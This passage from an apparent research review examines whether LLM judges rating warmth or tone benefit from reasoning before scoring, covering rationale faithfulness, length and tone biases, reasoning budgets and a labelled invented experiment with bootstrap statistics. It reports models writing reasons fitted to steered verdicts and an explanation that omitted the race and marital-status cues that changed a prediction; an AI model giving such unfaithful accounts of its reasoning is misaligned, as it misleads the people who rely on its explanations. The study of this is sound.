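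Two further tests are closer to the example of the long, warm reply. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text and, in a separate test, rewrote one in a more confident tone without changing its facts. Padding shifted the basic judge's verdicts toward the longer summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail. The confident tone had about the same effect on verdicts, and 48% to 67% of the explanations used language that fitted the tone. Both shifts were somewhat larger with the criteria.

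### Fixing the evidence before the preference

Tapwal and colleagues call their remedy Proof-Before-Preference. It works in three steps:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion and quotes the passages that support it. It may not give a verdict.
2. The notes are now fixed. The judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

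The judge collects its evidence before it gives a verdict and can't add to it afterward, so it can't choose reasons to suit a verdict it has already given. A reader can check the quotations, which is useful even if the notes leave something out. Under this procedure, padding and a confident tone shifted the verdicts by at most 2 points. This is encouraging for personality ratings, because researchers can't hide a reply's length or tone from the judge the way they can hide a label.

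However, the procedure called 82% to 94% of the blind pairs ties. That is close to people's judgments of these summaries, which were meant to be nearly equivalent. But a judge that finds most pairs equal will also look resistant to any cue, and the study doesn't test whether this judge can still detect small, real differences, which are often the ones that matter in rating warmth. The printed prompt also shows the labels during the note-taking, so they could still influence which passages the judge quotes. The study gives no confidence intervals and doesn't measure the cost of the additional steps.

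### Reasons written for an existing verdict

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked inside the model for a cause of its judgments. They recorded Qwen2.5-14B's activations while it judged 175 statements on contested topics, such as whether abortion should be legal. One direction in the activations correlated at 0.89 with whether the model supported or opposed a statement.

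Shifting the model's activations along this direction, similar to steering with a persona vector, changed its ratings of the statements and whether it classified news headlines as positive or negative. The direction had a correlation of 0.995 with one that separates true from false statements about the alphabet. The model therefore seems to use much the same internal signal for "this is good" and "this is true".

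The next experiments tested whether the signal also shapes the reasoning. The model had to reason before answering simple questions, for example whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. When the researchers pushed it toward the wrong answer, it often wrote reasoning that led there, such as that "i" comes before "h". The push affected the answers more when the model reasoned first than when it answered first.

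On open questions, the model produced arguments for whichever side the researchers pushed it toward. At the strongest push, 66.7% of the arguments were still sound when the push was in one direction and 36.7% when it was in the other. A reader would have found many of them convincing, even though the conclusion came from an intervention unrelated to the topic.

If a warmth judge works like this, its early impression of the reply could settle the verdict, and it would then look for evidence to support that verdict. The score could still be accurate if the impression was. This would help explain why reasoning first often makes little difference to how well the judge agrees with people. The crowding-out idea is roughly the opposite, with easily named reasons overriding the impression. Both may happen in different cases, because prompts that ask for faults shift scores, which shows that reasons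 can also change the verdict.

The experiment shows that a model can write reasons for a verdict someone else imposed, but it does not measure how often a model does this without interference. Lu and colleagues found a similar direction in eight models, but they did not test personality, and their closest task to tone was classifying headlines.

### First impressions of people on video

The closest work on personality ratings uses video instead of text. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice?*, gave 27 models 1,104 clips of about fifteen seconds, each showing one person speaking. Viewers had already rated the speakers on the Big Five. The models had to do three things:

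- rate each trait on a five-point scale
- explain the ratings with evidence from the clip
- answer about five multiple-choice questions per clip on what the person did, when, and what it suggests about a trait

A rating counted as correct if the model got at least half of the five traits exactly right. On average, 51% of a model's correct ratings were "ungrounded", meaning the model answered fewer than half of the clip's questions correctly. Models passed all three parts on 10.4% of clips on average, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so on 33.5%.

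| Model | Traits rated correctly | Questions answered correctly | Correct ratings that were ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1% | 66.5% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 66.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 31.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.6% | 17.5% | 87.9% |

GPT-4o rated people almost as well as GPT-5.5, though it identified much less of what was in the clips, so the ratings alone would hardly reveal that difference. Most of the top-ranked models can reason, but they are also newer and better at reading video, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

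Despite this result, the ungrounded ratings may have used the evidence. The questions are separate from the model's own explanation, and some are very hard, such as naming the action inside a small rectangle of the picture at 12.6 seconds. A model might base a high extraversion rating on a broad smile and still not know exactly when the smile appeared. Kang and colleagues also dropped the questions that both GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model could answer from the wording alone, which removed some of GPT-4o mini's easiest points. Its score of 17.5% is barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing.

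### Changing the evidence that a rationale cites

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* Their models judged whether an image makes a message such as "Make coffee at home" persuasive. Four people rated each image, and the researchers kept only the images on which at least three of them agreed.

Asking for a rationale first lowered balanced accuracy (the average accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images) for three of the four models. The largest drop was from 65.2% to 56.9%, and the one gain was from 50.6% to 52.0%. In their rationales, the models often treated the presence of an object related to the message as enough to make an image persuasive. One model judged a coffee image persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, but people had found it unpersuasive.

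The study measures separately whether the image supports what the rationale claims, whether the decision follows from the rationale, and whether the decision depends on the evidence cited. For the last of these, one model turns the rationale into an instruction for weakening the cited evidence, and an image editor carries it out. The judge then sees the edited image:

sensitivity = log p(decision | original image) − log p(decision | edited image)

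A positive value means the judge became less confident in its decision once the cited evidence was weaker. For the warm reply, the test would be to delete the kind sentences and check whether the probability of a 5 falls.

Lee and colleagues also trained models on rationales written by larger models. On average, the image supported 79.3% of the trained models' rationales, compared with 61.5% of the untrained models', and the trained models' decisions followed from their rationales about 9 percentage points more often. But the untrained models' decisions depended more on the evidence they cited, so by this measure training did not make the rationales more faithful.

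Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. The edits can change other things in the image, and people judged that about 75% of them had shifted the image's persuasiveness as intended. Several lines of reasoning can also lead to the same decision, so a drop in confidence doesn't prove that the model followed the reasons it gave.

No one appears to have published a test like this on judges that rate personality or tone in text. The closest experiments are those with labelled stories and padded summaries, and both suggest that a warmth judge's rationale could easily leave out what affected its score. Irrelevant cues are also harder to identify for personality. Adding a false date to a story doesn't change the story itself, but exclamation marks are a sign of enthusiasm, and readers may find longer replies warmer. A cue counts as a bias only if it affects the judge's ratings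 more than readers' ratings, so a test would also need human ratings of the altered texts.

### What an unfaithful rationale is good for

A rationale can help people find a judge's flaws even if it doesn't fully reflect what caused the score. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated one-sentence interpretations of what teachers and their interviewer meant in conversation, and it explained each score. People also rated 60 of the interpretations, and the researchers read Claude's explanations where its ratings differed most from theirs.

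One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation described the interviewer as astonished. People gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness, which in that rubric means staying grounded in the context, and objected that it added information the speaker had not stated. In another case, the speaker said little more than "for math teacher", and the interpretation described extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave it 5, while people gave it 2.22.

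The explanations suggest that the judge treated "grounded in the context" as "close to the literal words". This is a concern when using a judge to rate tone, which is rarely stated outright. Without the explanations, the researchers would have known that the judge disagreed with people but would have had less idea why. The coherence ratings didn't help with this, since 59 of the 60 interpretations got the top mark with much the same comment.

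The researchers took the explanations at face value, and the sample is small. The second explanation is also misleading, because the judge called the interpretation faithful to the speaker's statement when the speaker had said no such thing.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers help people predict how the models will answer similar questions. It also reports a case where an explanation failed to do this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year and gave their occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced but kept the occupation, the model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

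An explanation is therefore most useful as a source of guesses to test. In the interview study, one could reword the rubric to allow reasonable inferences and have the judge rescore the "astonished" interpretation. If the score rises toward the human score of 4.89, the reason the judge gave, unstated information, probably did explain the low score.

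## Does the form or length of the reasoning matter?

Judges that reason first often do no better than judges that give only a number, but the reasoning that prompts ask for varies widely in kind, and its length ranges from a sentence to thousands of words. A judge that doesn't improve when told to "think step by step" may still improve when given a list of things to look for, or examples of how readers reach their scores.

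### What each form adds beyond extra words

The table applies five forms of reasoning to the warmth of the reply about the failed driving test.

| Form | What the judge writes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Free analysis | Whatever it notices about the reply | Only the judge's own words |
| Fixed criteria | A remark on sympathy, one on reassurance and one on the advice | A list of what to look at |
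| Quoted evidence | "That's a rotten day" as a sign of sympathy | Passages that a reader can check |
| Questionnaire items | A number for each statement, such as "The reply shows concern for the person's feelings" | A definition of the trait in terms of behaviour |
| Reasoning learned from human ratings | An analysis like those that led to readers' scores on other replies | Information about where readers draw the line between scores |

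Free-form analysis gives the judge no new information, so it can help only by making better use of the text. The case analysis in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, as in maths and coding. Reasoning changed little when the right choice was obvious, and it hurt when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. A judge rating warmth could similarly start considering whether the advice is sound.

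Fixed criteria should limit that drift, but much of their benefit doesn't depend on written reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues' safety rubric, PRISM's labels and PsyCoT's questionnaire items all helped even when the judges wrote no reasoning, probably because they better described what to look for.

Quoted evidence made judges harder to sway in the evidence-first procedure, but they also called most pairs ties. More structure can make a judge worse. RAND, an American research organisation, compared several automatic grading methods and found that a single rubric reduced the average error most consistently, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the grade into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Splitting warmth into sympathy, reassurance and advice could also fail, because the judge still has to combine the parts and a reader's impression may not be their average.

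### Reconstructing reasons from human ratings

A list of criteria tells the judge what to look for, but not how much of it readers expect before they give a 4 instead of a 3. Human raters could explain this, but they rarely write down their reasons because it takes much longer than giving a number. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, used language models to fill in the missing reasons:

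1. They collected texts that people had already rated. Where they had each rater's score, they dropped texts on which the raters disagreed widely and took the median of the remaining scores.
2. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, rated each text 16 times under the original guidelines and wrote a thinking trace each time.
3. They discarded every trace that ended in a different rating from the human one and kept the first that matched.

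This method is called rejection sampling. In one of the traces it produced, the model describes a story's imagery as vivid but its scene changes as jarring, and gives the story a 2 for engagement.

The filter checks the score but not the quality of the reasoning. A model that picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 tries 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Zhang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a trace whose score matches the human rating is only more likely to resemble a person's reasoning. They don't test whether it does, only whether the traces are useful.

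They first used the traces to continue the training of a small open judge, which is called fine-tuning. The training minimises

−log p(trace, rating | text) = −log p(trace | text) − log p(rating | text, trace)

The term with p(trace | text) trains the judge to write traces like the selected ones, and the other term trains it to give the human rating after such a trace. For comparison, they trained a judge on the ratings alone. The table gives Kendall's tau with human ratings for an 8-billion-parameter judge, using traces from DeepSeek-R1.

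| Task | Before training | Trained on traces and ratings | Trained on ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: complexity | 0.177 | 0.463 | 0.329 |
| Stories: engagement | 0.275 | 0.048 | 0.166 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.322 | 0.283 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.193 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| Translations | 0.171 | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Chatbot replies: correctness | 0.162 | 0.297 | 0.103 |
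| Chatbot replies: helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.191 |

Training on ratings alone left the average about where it started, so the traces seem to account for the gain. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the ratings-only judge learned all the tasks together, while each judge trained on traces learned only one. The starting model was also a reasoning model, so training it to skip its reasoning probably disrupted how it normally works.

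Engagement is the most subjective of the eight tasks and the closest to tone, and training made the judge worse at ranking stories by it. Tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048 with DeepSeek-R1's traces and to 0.179 with those from gpt-oss-120b. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suspect they had too few good examples. However, the judge's average squared error on engagement improved from 1.94 to 1.36. It may have learned roughly which scores readers tend to give without learning which stories they find engaging.

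The gain was largest for complexity, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the training on a Llama model, where tau fell from 0.324 to 0.315. The gain of 0.044 on fluency was not statistically significant.

The choice of material also favours reasoning. Zhang, Gao and colleagues picked tasks because they call for deliberation instead of intuition, and none of them concerns warmth, humour or persona fidelity. Dropping texts on which raters disagreed removed almost half of the story ratings, where readers' tastes matter most.

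### Turning the traces into better guidelines

Most companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their best models on full thinking traces, so the researchers also used the traces to rewrite the guidelines in the prompt. They had a language model summarise ten traces per score into a step-by-step procedure. To make the rating scale more precise, they had a model extract short criticisms from 50 traces per score, grouped similar criticisms, and had a model turn the most typical ones into a description of each score.

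The original guidelines defined a complexity score of 2 as a somewhat simple story with few elaborate elements. The new guidelines add that these elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. On one story that people had rated 2, Claude gave a 1 and DeepSeek a 3 under the old guidelines, and both gave a 2 under the new ones.

The next table gives the average tau of four judges: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

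| Task | Original guidelines | Rewritten from DeepSeek-R1 traces | Rewritten from gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: complexity | 0.428 | 0.512 | 0.401 |
| Stories: engagement | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.391 |
| Student essays | 0.421 | 0.491 | 0.459 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.190 |
| Translations | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.356 |
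| Chatbot replies: correctness | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| Chatbot replies: helpfulness | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.376 |
| Average | 0.316 | 0.361 | 0.341 |

Judgments of engagement improved with both sets of traces, even though fine-tuning had made them worse. This is encouraging for tone, but only the gain with gpt-oss-120b's traces was statistically significant. Several other gains were about 0.02 or less. When the researchers varied the number of traces behind the engagement guidelines, tau moved between 0.363 and 0.396, so a difference of 0.02 could easily come from an arbitrary choice like that one.

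After the rewrite with DeepSeek-R1's traces, the judges agreed less with one another about engagement (their intraclass correlation fell from 0.883 to 0.810) but more with people. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest that the original guidelines had encouraged a bias that all the judges shared. Choosing guidelines by agreement between judges would have favored the original version, even though its ratings agreed less with people's.

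For engagement, either half of the rewrite alone worked about as well as both together. Tau was 0.372 with only the new procedure, 0.380 with only the new scale and 0.380 with both. For the consistency of summaries, nearly all the improvement came from the new scale.

The researchers also tried explanations written after the rating was known, since many companies hide their models' thinking traces. A model saw the text and the human rating and explained how someone could arrive at that rating. The researchers then deleted any mention of the rating and kept the explanation only if another model could reach the same rating from it.

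| Task | Original guidelines | From thinking traces | From after-the-fact explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: engagement | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.330 |
| Chatbot replies: correctness | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.376 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.172 |

After-the-fact explanations achieved only about a third of the gain on engagement, though Zhang, Gao and colleagues call this approach highly effective. On correctness, the explanations matched the traces in tau, but the squared error rose from 1.92 to 2.28. They may have worked less well for engagement because any score is easy to justify once it is known.

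In the printed examples, the judges wrote out reasons under both versions of the guidelines, so the improvement probably came from the content of the new guidelines. A judge that gives only a number might benefit just as much, but the study didn't test this. Someone should also read machine-written guidelines before using them, because the full example for complexity ends with an instruction to rate only engagement, though this may be a mistake in the printed version.

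### Structured reasoning in mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges* compares free and structured reasoning on competition mathematics, using solutions that people had graded. Free reasoning often made the judges less consistent and had no significant effect on their performance. Structured reasoning restored the lost consistency, and the resulting scores often matched human grades better than scores given without written reasons. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

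The most reliable method was even simpler, with the judge comparing the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. It ranked among the three best methods for all five models. More elaborate procedures, including debates between judges, consistently did worse than simple ones.

*Mixture of Graders* tested 13 grading strategies on the same two benchmarks and also found that comparison with a reference was the best single strategy on average. In hindsight, however, another strategy would have been best for 76% of the problems. This is weak evidence for choosing a strategy per problem, because the figure would be about 92% (12 out of 13) if all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by chance. A small model trained to pick a strategy for each problem provides better evidence, since it reduced squared error by up to 27.8%.

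These gains may not extend to judging tone. A structured prompt can make the judge check the steps of a proof in order, and a reference solution shows what a complete answer contains. Warmth has no reference solution, because the reply to the learner driver could be warm in many ways. A judge working through a checklist might find sympathy, reassurance and useful advice but miss that the reply as a whole sounds brisk.

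The closest thing to a reference answer would be a few replies that readers have already scored. *PersonaEval* found that solved examples helped, but they did not help consistently in Bavaresco and colleagues' tests.

### Does longer reasoning help?

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small language models as judges under two output limits. With 10 tokens, the judge had room only for a verdict, and with 8,192 it reasoned step by step first. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. Thirteen judges could work under both limits. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of them on GSM-Plus, a set of maths problems, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

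| Judge | GSM-Plus, 10 tokens | GSM-Plus, 8,192 tokens | WinoGrande, 10 tokens | WinoGrande, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.0 | 85.5 | 58.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7 | 91.6 | 71.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 75.5 |
| Phi-4 | 97.0 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 92.7 |

The longer budget lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM-Plus by 10.5 points and raised Qwen3-4B's score on WinoGrande by 23.1 points. On the maths problems, the judge only needs to compare the final answer with the reference. With the longer budget, Qwen2.5-3B tended to follow the solution's plausible working and reach the wrong verdict.

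Laddha and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the task, not the judge, determines which budget is better. On WinoGrande, the budget that helped Qwen3-4B so much lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 16 points and made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B. Short verdicts were better for eight of the 13 judges on maths, and long ones were better for eight of the 13 on general reasoning.

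The conditions differed in more than length. The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, and the Qwen3 judges used thinking mode under the long budget. Laddha and colleagues also tested no budgets between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so their results can't show whether a few sentences of reasoning would be enough.

Laddha and colleagues also had the judges rate the quality of summaries and conversations, but only with the long budget. Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning share a base model, so their ratings can be compared. On summaries, Phi-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.520 on average and 0.423 for fluency, while Phi-4-Reasoning's correlated at 0.479 and 0.367. On 80 conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's correlation was much higher (0.570 against 0.215), but the reference scores came from two large language models. They recommend judges trained to reason for rating quality,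 but their evidence for this is agreement with other models.

Larger models also vary in how they respond to extra reasoning. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof. Its agreement with the reference verdicts stayed at 84%, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), where judges check whether a reply meets each of several requirements, turning reasoning on made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more consistent and Claude Haiku 4.5 less consistent.

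None of these comparisons covers warmth, humour or persona fidelity. The closest test of reasoning length is by Larionov and colleagues, who found that o3-mini rated summaries about as accurately with more reasoning effort as with less.

*How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) tests a more subjective quality, with three models rating the creativity of AI-generated images and hand-drawn sketches. Turning reasoning on made essentially no difference to how well Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5v Turbo agreed with human ratings, and it lowered Qwen 3.6 Plus's agreement by about 0.07 on both sets. Warmth ratings may behave similarly. But the paper compares only reasoning on and off, so it doesn't show whether a few sentences of reasoning would work better than several thousand tokens.

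## How can one find out for a particular judge and trait?

The effect of reasoning before rating changes with the model, the prompt and the attribute, so a researcher can't determine from published results whether it helps a particular judge rate warmth. But the researcher can test this directly with a fairly small experiment. Suppose three people rate each of 200 chatbot replies for warmth from 1 to 5. One model then rates the same replies under three prompts, which ask for only a rating, reasoning followed by a rating, or a rating followed by reasoning. This example and its results are invented, but a real test would use the same calculations.

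### Choosing replies and raters

If the researcher picked only very warm and very cold replies, all three prompts would probably do similarly well. A purely random sample could also fail to separate them, because most everyday replies may be about equally warm. One compromise is to sort a large pool into five bands from cold to warm and draw 40 replies from each. A different model should do the sorting, because sorting by the direct ratings would spread those ratings out more than the reasoned ones and give them an unfair advantage.

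The choice of replies greatly affects the figures. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%. Its score on a standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality. So the judge should rate the same 200 replies under all three prompts, and the correlations shouldn't be compared with those from another sample.

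The human ratings need a check too. In the example, any two raters correlate at 0.45 on average, so the mean of the three has a reliability of 0.71 and limits even a perfect judge to a correlation of 0.84. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark that rates drawings, gives a rule for how many raters bring the reliability of their average to at least 0.75:

k = 3(1 − R) / R, rounded up

Here R is the reliability of one rater. With R = 0.45, four raters are needed, so three are slightly too few. Some ratings are much less reliable. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings averaged by occupation had a reliability of about 0.09, which would cap the correlation with them at roughly 0.30. No change of prompt could show much gain against ratings like these.

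### Changing only the reasons

The three prompts should use the same model, settings, rubric and scale, and differ only in the final instruction. If the reasoning-first prompt names sympathy, reassurance and advice, the direct prompt should name them too. Otherwise, an effect of the list could be mistaken for an effect of the reasoning. The rating-first prompt shows how much asking for reasons changes the score by itself. A researcher who also wants to rely on the rationales needs to run the cue-change tests described earlier.

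The rating scale can matter as much as the reasoning. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 texts on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models ran without thinking mode and gave only a number. Their average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale (an intraclass correlation of 0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). The gap was wider for summaries, at 0.582 on 0–5 and 0.463 on 0–10. But on MT-Bench, which contains answers to open-ended requests, agreement was highest on 0–10. Each benchmark supplied only 25 texts, too few to show which scale is best for a given attribute. The study is still a good reason not to compare a direct rating out of 100 with a reasoned rating out of 5.

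Differences can also come from a prompt's wording. Yagubyan (2026) found in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that a second prompt with the same meaning changed a judge's majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. The researcher should therefore write at least two versions of each prompt. If reasoning first helps with one wording and hurts with the other, the effect probably comes from the wording.

One also has to check that the judge gives its direct ratings without reasoning first. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions with thinking mode off or at its lowest setting. The models still wrote some reasoning in 46% of their answers to multiple-choice questions. When the prompt also told them to answer without reasoning, the share fell to 5%. On open-ended questions, the same instruction reduced it only from nearly 100%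 to 62%.

A rating from 1 to 5 resembles a multiple-choice question, so a strict instruction to give only the score will probably work for most judges, though the study included no rating tasks. Compliance also varied widely between models. On multiple-choice questions about the humanities, with thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer 95.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.7% of the time. The researcher should therefore count how many direct outputs contain only a score and report the number, though this count can't reveal reasoning that the model's provider hides. Forcing the output is riskier. When Lei and colleagues started the answer for the model with "The answer is", the average accuracy of four models on multiple-choice questions fell from 78% to 60%. If forcing made the direct judge less accurate in this way, reasoning first would look better than it is.

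Finally, the researcher should repeat each call, because a single score per reply doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from chance. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair, and setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. The pairs were close in quality, which makes inconsistency more likely, but middling warmth ratings are also hard to decide. In the example, five calls per reply and prompt come to 3,000 calls.

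### Reading correlation, average and spread separately

The table gives the invented results for the first call on each reply. The last row gives the correlation between the first call's scores and the second's.

| | Direct rating | Rating first | Reasoning first | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's average | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 | |
| Average score | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
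| Standard deviation across replies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Correlation between two calls | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | |

Rating first barely differs from direct rating, so the request for reasons does little by itself. Reasoning first orders the replies slightly better. It also lowers the average by half a point and bunches the scores together. A single error figure would hide these differences, because

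(root-mean-square error)² = (difference in averages)² + S_J² + S_H² − 2r · S_J · S_H

S_J and S_H are the standard deviations of the judge's and people's scores. The error is 0.93 for direct rating and 0.76 for reasoning first. If reasoning first had changed only the average and spread of the judge's scores and kept the correlation at 0.52, the error would still have fallen to 0.81. About three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from the change in average and spread, not from recognising warmth better.

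Rescaling the direct ratings achieves the same thing with almost no extra computation. With the best straight-line adjustment, their error is 0.9 × √(1 − 0.52²) = 0.77, practically the same as the error of the unadjusted reasoned ratings. The researcher should fit the adjustment on one set of replies and measure the error on another.

### Is a gain of 0.06 more than luck?

Another 200 replies would have given somewhat different correlations. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the gain would vary, using only the replies at hand:

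1. Draw 200 replies from the 200 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each reply brings along its human average, its direct rating and its reasoned rating.
2. In this new set, calculate the correlation of each kind of rating with the human averages, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences. The range that leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% is the 95% interval.

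Three of the draws might look like this:

| Draw | Direct rating | Reasoning first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.57 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.02 |

Suppose that the direct and reasoned ratings correlate at 0.65 with each other. The interval for the gain then runs from about −0.03 to 0.15. It includes both zero and gains large enough to be worthwhile, so the test doesn't establish whether reasoning first helps. An interval from −0.02 to 0.02 would have shown that reasoning makes little difference.

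An easy set of replies raises both correlations, so drawing the same replies for both conditions lets the subtraction cancel that shared effect. Separate draws would widen the interval to about −0.08 to 0.20. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is also a poor test, because they can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly above zero. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares judges with human raters this way and finds overlap on seven of eight qualities, which is weaker evidence of parity than an interval for the difference would be.

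*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), which compares automatic measures of translation quality, counts the best measure as better than a rival only if it wins in at least 95% of the draws. The example doesn't meet that standard either, since reasoning first is ahead in about 90% of draws. If the true gain were 0.06, the researcher would need roughly 1,000 replies for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

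The researcher should resample in units that match how the replies arose. If the 200 replies come from 40 conversations, replies from the same conversation probably resemble each other, so the researcher should resample whole conversations, as the study of voice agents does with whole sessions to compute its intervals. If the replies come from several chatbots and the result should hold for others, the researcher can resample the chatbots too, as *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) does with summarisation systems.

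### What the same money buys in direct ratings

A reasoned rating costs more than a direct one, so comparing one of each favours reasoning. Suppose the prompt and the reply being rated take up 400 tokens, the score takes 2 and the rationale 200, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. A direct rating then costs 400 + 5 × 2 = 410 units and a reasoned one 400 + 5 × 202 = 1,410. The researcher could average three direct ratings for the price of one reasoned rating.

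The Spearman–Brown formula works for repeated calls to a judge as it does for several human raters. Together with the attenuation formula, it predicts the correlation with people after averaging k calls from r₁, the correlation of a single call, and R, the correlation between two calls:

r_k = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)R))

For three direct ratings, r₃ = 0.52 × √(3 / 2.4) = 0.58, the same as for one reasoned rating. Finding this out doesn't take many calls. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) predicted the reliability of an average of 13 human ratings from two ratings per item, while measuring it directly took 26 ratings per item.

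| Cost per reply | Direct ratings | Correlation | Reasoned ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 units | 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| About 4,200 units | 10 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.64 |
| No limit | Unlimited | 0.62 | Unlimited | 0.67 |

In this example, reasoning first is worth paying for only on a larger budget. The predictions are uncertain, so the researcher should also run the paired bootstrap on the actual averages. The interval for the difference between three direct ratings and one reasoned rating would be roughly −0.08 to 0.08. If the provider reveals the probability of each score, a single weighted direct rating could come close to the 0.62 of unlimited direct calls for the price of one call.

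Averaging five calls under each prompt also makes the comparison more precise. The expected gain becomes 0.05, with an interval of about −0.01 to 0.11, about a third narrower than before. Narrowing the interval this much with single calls would take more than twice as many replies rated by people.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

As more calls are averaged, the direct ratings' correlation with the human ratings levels off at 0.62, although the human ratings are reliable enough to allow 0.84. The remaining gap is systematic error, such as treating length as warmth, which averaging doesn't remove because it recurs in every call. When two calls correlate at 0.95, even unlimited averaging raises the correlation with human ratings by less than 3%.

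Such errors often run in one direction. In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists, accepting 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Comparing a judge's output with correct labels reveals this kind of leniency, but repeating the calls doesn't. For warmth, the comparison is with human ratings.

Reasoning first is most likely to help here, because an analysis might lead the judge to weigh different features of the reply. It could also add a systematic error, such as rating more harshly after listing faults. Another option is to average ratings from different models, whose mistakes may partly cancel. However, the Spearman–Brown formula assumes interchangeable raters, and *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats the formula's predicted reliability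 for five judges from several companies as an upper bound.

### Can the judge replace a human rater?

The better of two prompts may still not be good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge is good enough, which needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings or that person's are closer to those of the remaining raters.

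Suppose three people give a reply 4, 4 and 2, and the judge gives it a 4. When the test leaves out the person who gave 2, the others both gave 4 and the judge wins. When it leaves out one who gave 4, the judge and that person tie, which counts for both. Over all the replies, the judge beats a person if a significance test supports

P(judge at least as close) > P(person at least as close) − ε

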